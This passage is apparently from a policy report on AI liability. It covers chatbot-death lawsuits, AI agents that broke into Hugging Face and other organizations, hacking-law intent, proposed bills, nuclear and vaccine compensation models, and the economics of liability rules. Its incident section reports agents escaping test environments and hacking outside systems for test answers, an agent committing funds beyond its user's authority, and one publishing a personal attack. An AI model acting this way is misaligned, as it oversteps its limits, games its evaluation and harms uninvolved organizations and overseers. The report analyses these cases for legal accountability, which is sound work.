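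The families can also answer that a defendant has to take its victims as they are, so an existing vulnerability doesn't excuse making it worse. They can add that a company can be a cause of harm without being the only one, as the Los Angeles jury found when it ruled against Meta and Google. OpenAI's account of more than 100 referrals could even help the Raines, because it suggests that the system repeatedly detected danger but kept talking to their son.

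OpenAI's argument about earlier problems may not work in every case. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias as having no history of mental illness and reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The group represents the Habibs, so its account is not neutral. But chat logs give families better evidence than most social media plaintiffs had, because a jury can read exactly what the chatbot wrote to the person and when.

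### Product or service

OpenAI has argued in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims. They could still sue for negligence, which differs little from strict liability when the claim concerns a product's design.

*Winter* helps OpenAI here too, but the Ninth Circuit left open the possibility that software could be a product, and it accepted that an aeronautical chart can be one, comparing it to a compass. A chatbot gives advice, as a book does, but it is also a tool that can store memories, check ages and end a conversation. Conway's approach of separating the app's features from its ideas seems the most workable so far, although judges will struggle with features, such as imitated empathy, that operate only through words.

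OpenAI has also argued that Adam Raine broke its terms, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. This defense is weak if OpenAI could foresee the violation, because manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a 16-year-old will ignore a rule about parental permission.

### Bills in Congress and New Jersey

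The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and state attorneys general could sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill would most help families in states whose courts consider chatbots a service.

The bill wouldn't remove the other defenses. Congress can't override the First Amendment by statute, and a family would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will expire when this Congress ends in January. Durbin is retiring then, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner.

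A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability for AI harm, but it does not appear to have become law. Such a rule could spare families the expense of proving that a safer design was feasible. Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard for a court to see. For example, a death can lead to a lawsuit against a chatbot company, but courts don't hear from users whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend. Limiting strict liability to a narrow set of cases, such as defects that harm minors, would reduce this problem.

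### Safety changes after the suits

Both companies have made their products safer for teenagers since families began suing them:

| Date | Change | Events around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces measures that include a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline | Garcia sues the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue that week |
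| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines had sued in August; federal regulators open an inquiry into chatbots |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families had sued; California passes its companion chatbot law |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June; Meta settles with the states |

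The lawsuits may not have caused the companies' changes, even though some match what plaintiffs requested. The events that led to the suits also brought bad publicity, hearings in Congress and new laws, any of which could have had the same effect. A feature that a company announces on the day of a lawsuit must have been in development beforehand.

OpenAI has made other safety changes without being prompted by a lawsuit. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, it withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become too flattering. Within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and two months before the families sued, it promised to report dangerous accounts to the police more often. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after the California coordination order, it said it did so because hardly anyone still chose the model.

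Internal documents showing why managers approved each change would be better evidence, as would a comparison with similar companies that had not been sued. A trial could make such documents public, but settlements usually keep them private. My best guess from the timing is that lawsuits sped up changes the companies would have made eventually.

American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making fixes. California makes an exception for strict product liability. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could show the jury OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design had been possible.

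### The closest earlier pattern

The chatbot cases most resemble the suits that avoided Section 230 by challenging the design of social media apps. California has coordinated both sets of private cases, states have sued both kinds of company for misleading parents, and defendants in both have paid to settle before a jury could decide. The legal tests mostly come from car cases, but carmakers fought enough of those cases to the end that appeals courts could write clear rules. AI companies have more reason to settle than carmakers did, because jurors would read the chat transcripts. A consent judgment with the states and a series of private settlements with families therefore seem more likely than a landmark ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

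## Harm to strangers from AI agents and catastrophic misuse

Unlike people who talk to a chatbot, the organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 did not choose to use the AI. None is publicly known to have received compensation, and US law may not entitle them to any. Courts also have few precedents on who should pay if a criminal uses a model to kill thousands of people.

### The break-ins of 2026

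Hugging Face runs a website where AI researchers share models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards turned off, when its agents escaped the test environment. They attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but apparently didn't tamper with the models and data that Hugging Face publishes. The company had to rebuild computers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it.

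Five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It later added that the models had used accounts on four other services. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the activity internally. But California's attorney general alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

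OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its review of 141,006 test runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude models had broken into three organizations. In the worst case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest break-in was in April, but the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had not noticed anything.

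More cases came out in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that some activity linked to Vanderbilt University had exposed one person's access key in a public log. Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared.

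Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that this was a public request, not a lawsuit, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by late July. OpenAI did give Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued since. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue also said there was "no malicious intent", which OpenAI could quote in any case that depends on intent.

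### Two lawsuits that wouldn't compensate the victims

Two plaintiffs, neither of them Hugging Face, have sued OpenAI over the attack. The first, a nonprofit law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, so LASST argues that it had to divert staff time and resources to respond to the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

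California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

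One of the state's claims relies on *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air. This could help the state because it wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to break in anywhere. Local governments in California made the same kind of claim against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected the theory in a case over opioid painkillers in 2021.

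California is also seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions recorded at Hugging Face, OpenAI would owe about $42.5 million. The government would keep the penalties in either case. OpenAI's investigation of the incident alone used computing worth an estimated $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). A court order restricting how OpenAI tests models could affect the company much more than the penalties.

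### The intent problem in hacking law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and victims can also sue under it. A person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly have broken this law. But a model isn't a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted an attack on Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

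One proposal relies on a clause about someone who intentionally accesses a computer and "recklessly causes damage". A plaintiff could argue that it was reckless to test a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so the plaintiff would still have to show that the access was intentional.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove that obstacle. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread out of control, but Morris had released it onto other people's computers on purpose. In 2021 a judge let a car owner sue Porsche over damage from a software update that Porsche had meant to send. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently didn't mean for its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

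LASST sued under California's hacking law, which requires a defendant to act "knowingly". It claims that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were willfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. A technical report that OpenAI released in August partly supports this claim. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But missing a warning is usually carelessness, and willful blindness takes much more to prove.

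Under California's AB 316, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, but a plaintiff who relies on the hacking law still has to prove knowledge.

The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This would happen if nobody intended the break-in and a negligence claim also failed, either because the developer was careful or because the victim lost only money. OpenAI may well have been careless, so the bigger obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face would probably be that its losses were mostly financial.

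### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

In these tests the developers were also the users, so they had nobody else to blame, except a contractor that helped run Anthropic's. Usually someone other than the developer gives the agent its task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) suggests that courts look for the moment when an agent departed from what its user had authorized.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another, the maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. The person running the agent had let it write blog posts but hadn't reviewed this one.

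Yao compares an AI agent that drifts from its task with an employee who goes on a private errand. Employers generally aren't liable for wrongs that employees commit on such errands. Yao pairs this rule with strict product liability, which would put more of the cost of such drift on developers.

A court could use the same comparison to hold the user liable, because an employer often remains liable for an employee who breaks the rules to get the job done. Agents don't run private errands. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass their test, and the Davos agent was still trying to get its user into the event.

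Yao wants courts to rely mainly on the log of what the user and the agent did. This is sensible, but a victim may have to sue before seeing the log. Delangue asked OpenAI for its agents' records, and by late July OpenAI had not promised to provide them.

### Catastrophes that a criminal causes

Someone who used a model to make a biological weapon would be liable for every death but couldn't pay for more than a few. The victims' families would probably sue the developer. Two older terrorism cases suggest different outcomes for such lawsuits.

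In 1993 terrorists set off a fertilizer bomb at the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The building's owner sued fertilizer makers for not making their product harder to detonate. In 1999 an appeals court ruled for the makers, partly because they didn't have to foresee that terrorists would turn fertilizer into a bomb.

But after the September 11, 2001 attacks, a federal judge let victims continue their suits against the airlines and Boeing. He reasoned that airlines screen passengers to keep hijackers off planes, so they could foresee the danger of letting hijackers board.

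AI developers look more like the airlines. Several of them test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, so they could hardly claim that such a crime was unforeseeable. Still, a victim's family would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the criminal couldn't have succeeded as easily without the model.

Congress may also step in before courts answer these questions. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. It also created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, who generally had to give up their right to sue. Nearly all the families accepted those terms.

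### Four proposals in Congress and outside it

| Proposal | Fault required | Who would be liable | Harm covered | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | None | Developers | Harm to third parties | House draft from October |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Recklessness, as Hawley described it | Developers for design, users for deployment | Hacking by agents | In the Senate since about October 1; not law |
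| Future of Life Institute's model bill | None | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | Template published in July |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Probably a lack of reasonable care | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | No public text as of mid-September |

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would help ordinary victims most, because it would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu describes it as an attempt to clarify liability when developers' agents cause harm. The available summaries don't make clear whether it covers purely financial loss. If it doesn't, it might do little for a company like Hugging Face.

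Senator Hawley said his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. But the bill could still help hacked companies, which often can't win a negligence suit over lost money. Stanciuc describes a more demanding standard for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, even if they didn't know they were being unreasonable.

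The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote its model bill for much larger disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that posted a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

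The model bill is almost the reverse of SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for 100 deaths if they had published safety reports. The institute's approach seems better, since it gives developers the strongest reason to be careful where mistakes would do the most harm. But it has two awkward thresholds. Families would not have to prove fault if there were at least 100 victims, so the families of 99 would have to rely on existing law. The institute's bill also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below that number.

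The fourth proposal relies more on regulation. Stan reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It was unclear whether victims could sue a developer for breaching its duty of care. If they couldn't, and the bill also overrode state negligence law, they would have fewer rights than they do now.

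Suppose a careful developer's agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's billing system. The hospital loses $20 million, but no patients get hurt. Under current law, the hospital would probably recover nothing. The CLAIM Act would make the developer pay, if the final text covers financial loss. The Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't help, because the developer wasn't reckless. The model bill would apply only if a court considered the outage a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Senate draft probably wouldn't apply.

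If the developer had ignored repeated warnings that its agents were escaping, the Hawley–Murphy bill might help the hospital. If 150 patients had died, their families could use the model bill and also sue for negligence under existing law.

### The case for relying on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

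One advantage of this position is that judges can apply a general duty of care to harms that legislators didn't predict. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable" enough for new situations. Relying on the common law also avoids rules that could slow American developers, a concern for Republican senators who want to stay ahead of China.

But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and warned that laws requiring intent could be hard to use against them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes the CLAIM Act better than existing law, under which a developer often isn't liable if it was careful or if the victim lost only money.

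Liability also can't work if victims don't know who harmed them. Two of the organizations that Claude models broke into didn't know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's. The White House has since told developers to report incidents and advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that do.

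President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. In June he ordered it to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, so the order may work better against criminals who use agents than against developers who lose control of them.

The administration recommends that states not penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. This is its most serious inconsistency, because if Congress enacted a broad version of the recommendation, victims of catastrophic misuse could lose the lawsuits that Bessent is counting on.

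### Pooled insurance for nuclear accidents

In the mid-1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and suppliers such as General Electric and Westinghouse feared that one accident could ruin them. A government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

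Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. It capped the nuclear industry's liability for one accident at $560 million, and the government promised to pay $500 million of that. Owners of commercial reactors have since taken over the government's share, and the money would now come in two layers:

1. The owner of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, up to about $158 million per reactor. The payments are spread over several years, with a limit of about $25 million a year.

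With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, including a small surcharge for legal costs. If an accident did $10 billion in damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and owners would pay about $100 million per reactor over about four years.

The insurance covers anyone who is liable, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whose part failed. After a sufficiently serious accident, the companies also give up most of their defenses, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. If damages exceed the cap, the companies owe nothing beyond it. Congress has promised to review any such accident and take whatever action it considers necessary, but it has not guaranteed full payment.

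The largest American test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which cost insurers about $71 million. No accident has reached the second layer. The cap could still be much too low, since compensation for Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has passed $60 billion, about four times the cap.

Congress originally passed the act for ten years, to help a new industry get started. Lawmakers have since renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. A temporary protection can therefore outlast its original end date.

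### No-fault payments for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s hundreds of parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Later research mostly didn't support the link, but the suits were expensive. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Prices rose sharply, some doctors ran short of the vaccine, and officials feared that children would go without it.

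Congress created a compensation program in 1986, and it opened in 1988. Buyers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. An injured person goes through these steps:

1. She files a claim against the federal government in a special court, usually within three years of her first symptoms.
2. If her injury is on an official list and began within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. For example, the list includes a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines. For other injuries she has to prove the cause, but never that the maker was careless.
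3. If she wins, the fund pays her medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000. It often pays her lawyer even if she loses.
4. If she is unhappy with the result, she can reject it and sue the maker. But the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design, so this is seldom worthwhile.

By 2025 the program had paid more than $5 billion. The $250,000 limits have not risen since 1986, when that sum was worth about $750,000 in today's money.

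The details of a compensation program matter a lot. People who believe COVID vaccines injured them have to use a separate, weaker federal program, which doesn't offer a court hearing or pay for lawyers. By 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 COVID claims.

### Whether Congress would do the same for AI

Congress limited lawsuits in both cases because it wanted an industry to exist and companies said they couldn't bear the risk. That pressure is largely missing for AI:

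| Pressure on Congress | Nuclear power, 1957 | Vaccines, 1986 | AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies refusing to operate | Yes | Yes, two of three makers had left | No |
| Too little insurance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since some insurers now exclude AI harm |
| Victims' advocates wanting a fund | No | Yes, some parents wanted faster payment | Not many; most want stronger rights to sue |

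AI developers have kept building larger models even though nobody has capped their liability. They may want protection, but they can't credibly say that AI development would stop without it.

Either program would also need changes to suit AI. If ten developers each promised the reactor owners' maximum of $158 million, their pool would total only about $1.6 billion. To match the nuclear pool, each developer would have to promise about $1.6 billion. The largest could probably afford that, but the pool would lose a tenth of its money if the accident bankrupted one of them. Nuclear plants also need a federal license, so the government can shut down a plant whose owner doesn't buy insurance. AI developers need no comparable license.

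A compensation program like the one for vaccines would be more useful for frequent, smaller losses. A hacked business could use its server logs to show what the agent did and collect the cost of cleaning up, without arguing about anyone's intent. A hypothetical tax of 75 cents a month on 50 million AI subscriptions would raise $450 million a year. Deaths blamed on chatbots would fit such a program less well because their cause is often disputed.

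If a model contributed to thousands of deaths, lawsuits could bankrupt a developer whose products hospitals, banks and the military rely on. Congress might then cap the developer's liability within days, as it did for the airlines after the September 11 attacks, and taxpayers would pay for much of the harm. Before a disaster, lawmakers could demand insurance, safety inspections and a shared fund in exchange for a cap, but developers have little reason to accept those terms while they can operate without them.

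## How each rule changes what a developer spends on safety

A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule and on how much money the developer has to lose. Simple arithmetic shows where the rules differ most, but there is little evidence on how real companies respond, and researchers disagree about what it means.

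### One safety measure under six rules

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Courts make roughly this comparison when they decide whether a carmaker should have used better brakes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion in property damage. A system for containing the agents would cost $60 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so the system is worth buying. But the developer will compare only the costs that it would bear itself:

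| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost without the system | With the system | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $160 million | Buys |
| Negligence | $200 million | $60 million | Buys |
| Immunity | $0 | $60 million | Skips |
| Contract capping damages at $100 million | $2 million | $61 million | Skips |
| Flat levy of $30 million that replaces lawsuits | $30 million | $90 million | Skips |
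| Safe harbor for completing a $20 million checklist | $20 million | $80 million | Skips |

These figures assume that the developer can pay any judgment and that every victim sues and proves their claim. The contract row also assumes that the victims are customers, because a contract's liability cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to it.

Under strict liability, a developer that buys a safety system still pays for the accidents the system fails to prevent. Under negligence, a court would consider it careless to skip a system that saves more than it costs. A developer that bought the system would owe nothing if an accident still happened, because it had been careful.

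A developer with immunity saves no money by preventing accidents. The VCR rule gives developers similarly little financial reason to prevent copyright infringement by users, because a developer that doesn't encourage infringement generally owes nothing for it, whether or not it installs filters.

A flat levy adds the same amount to both costs and so doesn't affect the choice. Neither do license fees for training data.

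The safe harbor produces the worst result in this example. The checklist cuts the chance of an accident only to 1.9%, so expected harm is still $190 million. The checklist itself costs $20 million, bringing the total to $210 million, compared with $200 million if the developer does nothing. The developer completes it anyway because doing so removes the threat of lawsuits.

A better safe harbor would protect the developer only if it used the $60 million system. This would work like a negligence rule, except that the developer would know in advance what it had to do. But if the developer expected to lose only $50 million a year in lawsuits without the safe harbor, it would forgo the system and risk the lawsuits.

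### Developers that can't pay in full

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when a company could do more damage than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because both would take everything. Shavell's model looks for the level of care that minimizes

x + p(x)L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the harm. If a company's assets, y, are smaller than L, strict liability leads it to minimize x + p(x)y instead. (This version assumes that the company doesn't mind risk.) The less it has to lose, the less it spends on care.

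If the developer in the example can pay only $4 billion, its expected payments under strict liability are $80 million a year without the containment system and $40 million with it. The system would save it $40 million but cost $60 million, so it doesn't buy it. Under negligence, spending $60 million on the system lets it avoid the whole $80 million, so it does. The developer must be able to pay more than $6 billion before buying the system saves it money under strict liability, but only more than $3 billion under negligence.

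Negligence could lose this advantage if courts could tell which accidents the system would have prevented. Half of the accidents that happen without the system would have happened with it too. If a court made the developer pay only for the other half, skipping the system would cost $40 million a year in damages, and the developer would skip it. The law professor Marcel Kahan made this argument about causation in 1989. Courts usually can't rerun an accident to find out what would have happened, but an expert might be able to rerun an AI agent's task many times with the missing safeguard in place.

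Other economists have challenged Shavell's result. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, by Richard MacMinn, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. One reason is that when a company faces bankruptcy, its safety spending comes partly at the expense of its victims, who can't collect money it has already spent. In the example, this effect makes the system only about $600,000 cheaper for the $4 billion developer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also argue that negligence can lead to less care.

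This problem is clearest for startups. Amir, Chriki and Omer point out in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2024) that a small company can give automated legal advice to thousands of people, while its assets might cover only a fraction of the damage from one systematic error. The largest developers could survive a $10 billion judgment, but some possible disasters would bankrupt even them. In a Noema article, Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no further financial reason to keep the disaster from getting worse.

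Shavell discusses several remedies, each with a drawback:

- The government could require a minimum level of assets. This would exclude some companies that could afford the expected harm, though not the worst case.
- Courts could hold richer parties liable, such as a parent company. This works best if those parties can control what the company does.
- Regulators could require the safety measure directly, if they know enough to choose the right one.
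- Prosecutors could threaten managers with prison, which is expensive to carry out.
- The government could make companies buy liability insurance, which helps only if insurers can tell who is careful.

For AI, regulation seems the most direct way to address the largest risks, because no developer's assets would cover the damages. But developers often know more about their models than regulators do, so liability would still be useful for giving them a reason to take precautions that regulators miss.

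### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the developer will run its agents. Suppose they are worth $120 million a year before safety and accident costs. Even with the containment system, those costs total $160 million a year, so it would be better not to run the agents. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay in full would lose $40 million a year and would stop running them. Under negligence, it would spend $60 million on the system, owe nothing for the remaining accidents and make a $60 million profit. The $4 billion developer would run them under either rule, but under strict liability it wouldn't use the system.

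One strong argument for strict liability is that many of the biggest decisions in AI are about how much to do, such as how powerful a model to train and how many agents to release. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of one of his law review articles, notes that under current negligence law a victim can't argue that a reasonable developer wouldn't have built the model at all.

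Victims also fail to recover damages for many harms, sometimes because they never learn who hurt them, as nearly happened to two of the organizations that Claude models broke into. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) compares this problem with that of companies that can't pay. In the example, a solvent developer buys the system only if it expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm under strict liability, or more than 30% under negligence. If nine in ten victims never sue, the developer won't buy it under either rule.

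Courts can misjudge reasonable care in either direction. Suppose a solvent developer has bought the containment system, but a court would still find it careless half the time, leaving it with expected damages of $50 million a year. It would pay $30 million for extra paperwork and tests that removed this risk, even if they prevented only $20 million of harm.

The opposite mistake may be more common with AI. If nobody outside the developer knows that the containment system is possible, a victim can't argue that a careful developer would have used it. Negligence then gives the developer no more reason to buy the system than immunity does. Under strict liability, the developer is liable whether or not the court knows about the system, so it still has a reason to buy it.

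The rules also affect whether a developer looks for dangers. Negligence can discourage safety tests, because a bad result may help a plaintiff prove carelessness. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so it has more to gain from learning about a danger early. It might still fear punitive damages, as Ford did after the Pinto case.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

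Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators can govern frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on other people. But nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system.

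Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting some of the expected liability for a catastrophe before one occurs. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that was a sign of a much larger risk, a court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a developer worth $10 billion supervises its agents poorly. Each year, this creates a 10% chance of a break-in that does $50 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage.

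1. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year.
2. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the threat of being sued over the catastrophe is worth only $10 million a year to it.
3. The missing $990 million a year has to come from the break-ins. They happen about once every ten years, so each one would carry punitive damages of $9.9 billion.

The developer would then have a reason to spend up to about $1 billion a year on better supervision. But the punitive damages would take nearly everything it has. If break-ins were ten times rarer, the punitive damages for each one would have to be about $99 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil concedes that the proposal wouldn't work well if warning incidents are rare, or if developers expect them to be.

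Weil also admits that developers might eliminate the warning incidents without reducing the larger risk. In the example, the developer could block its agents from the websites they usually break into without supervising them any better. Weil would therefore make the punitive damages depend heavily on how much the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

A jury would have trouble estimating this. It would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the punitive damages would fall from $9.9 billion to about $1 billion.

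Another problem with Weil's proposal is that a developer that could lose $9.9 billion over a break-in has a very strong reason not to tell a victim who hasn't noticed it. The proposal would probably need a legal duty to report incidents, with penalties large enough to deter developers from hiding them.

Existing law is another obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Courts could change this themselves, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely. A statute might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the ratio in the example is 198 to one.

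Weil would add strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a new model before training or releasing it, which could restrain managers who don't take the risk seriously. This part of the plan doesn't depend on warning incidents and seems more practical, at least for harms small enough to insure.

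### Liability and innovation

Companies often argue that liability discourages new products. In theory it could also encourage them, because a company can reduce its legal costs by inventing something safer.

In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers' spending on liability insurance with their spending on research and development in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs. But the study compared different companies at roughly one time. Companies that do a lot of research may also sell riskier products and pay more for insurance, which would produce a similar pattern even if liability had no effect.

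*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines something closer to an experiment. In the late 1980s, jaw implants and silicone breast implants began to fail. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the jaw implants and could afford to pay. In response, other suppliers began cutting off sales to makers of all kinds of implants.

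The researchers compared US patents from 1985 to 1995 for implants, such as heart valves, with patents for medical devices that don't go in the body. They left out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost interest in implants.

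DuPont and the other suppliers kept patenting new materials at about the same rate, because implant makers were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they didn't help design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract any benefit from avoiding dangerous implants, so the net cost could be lower.

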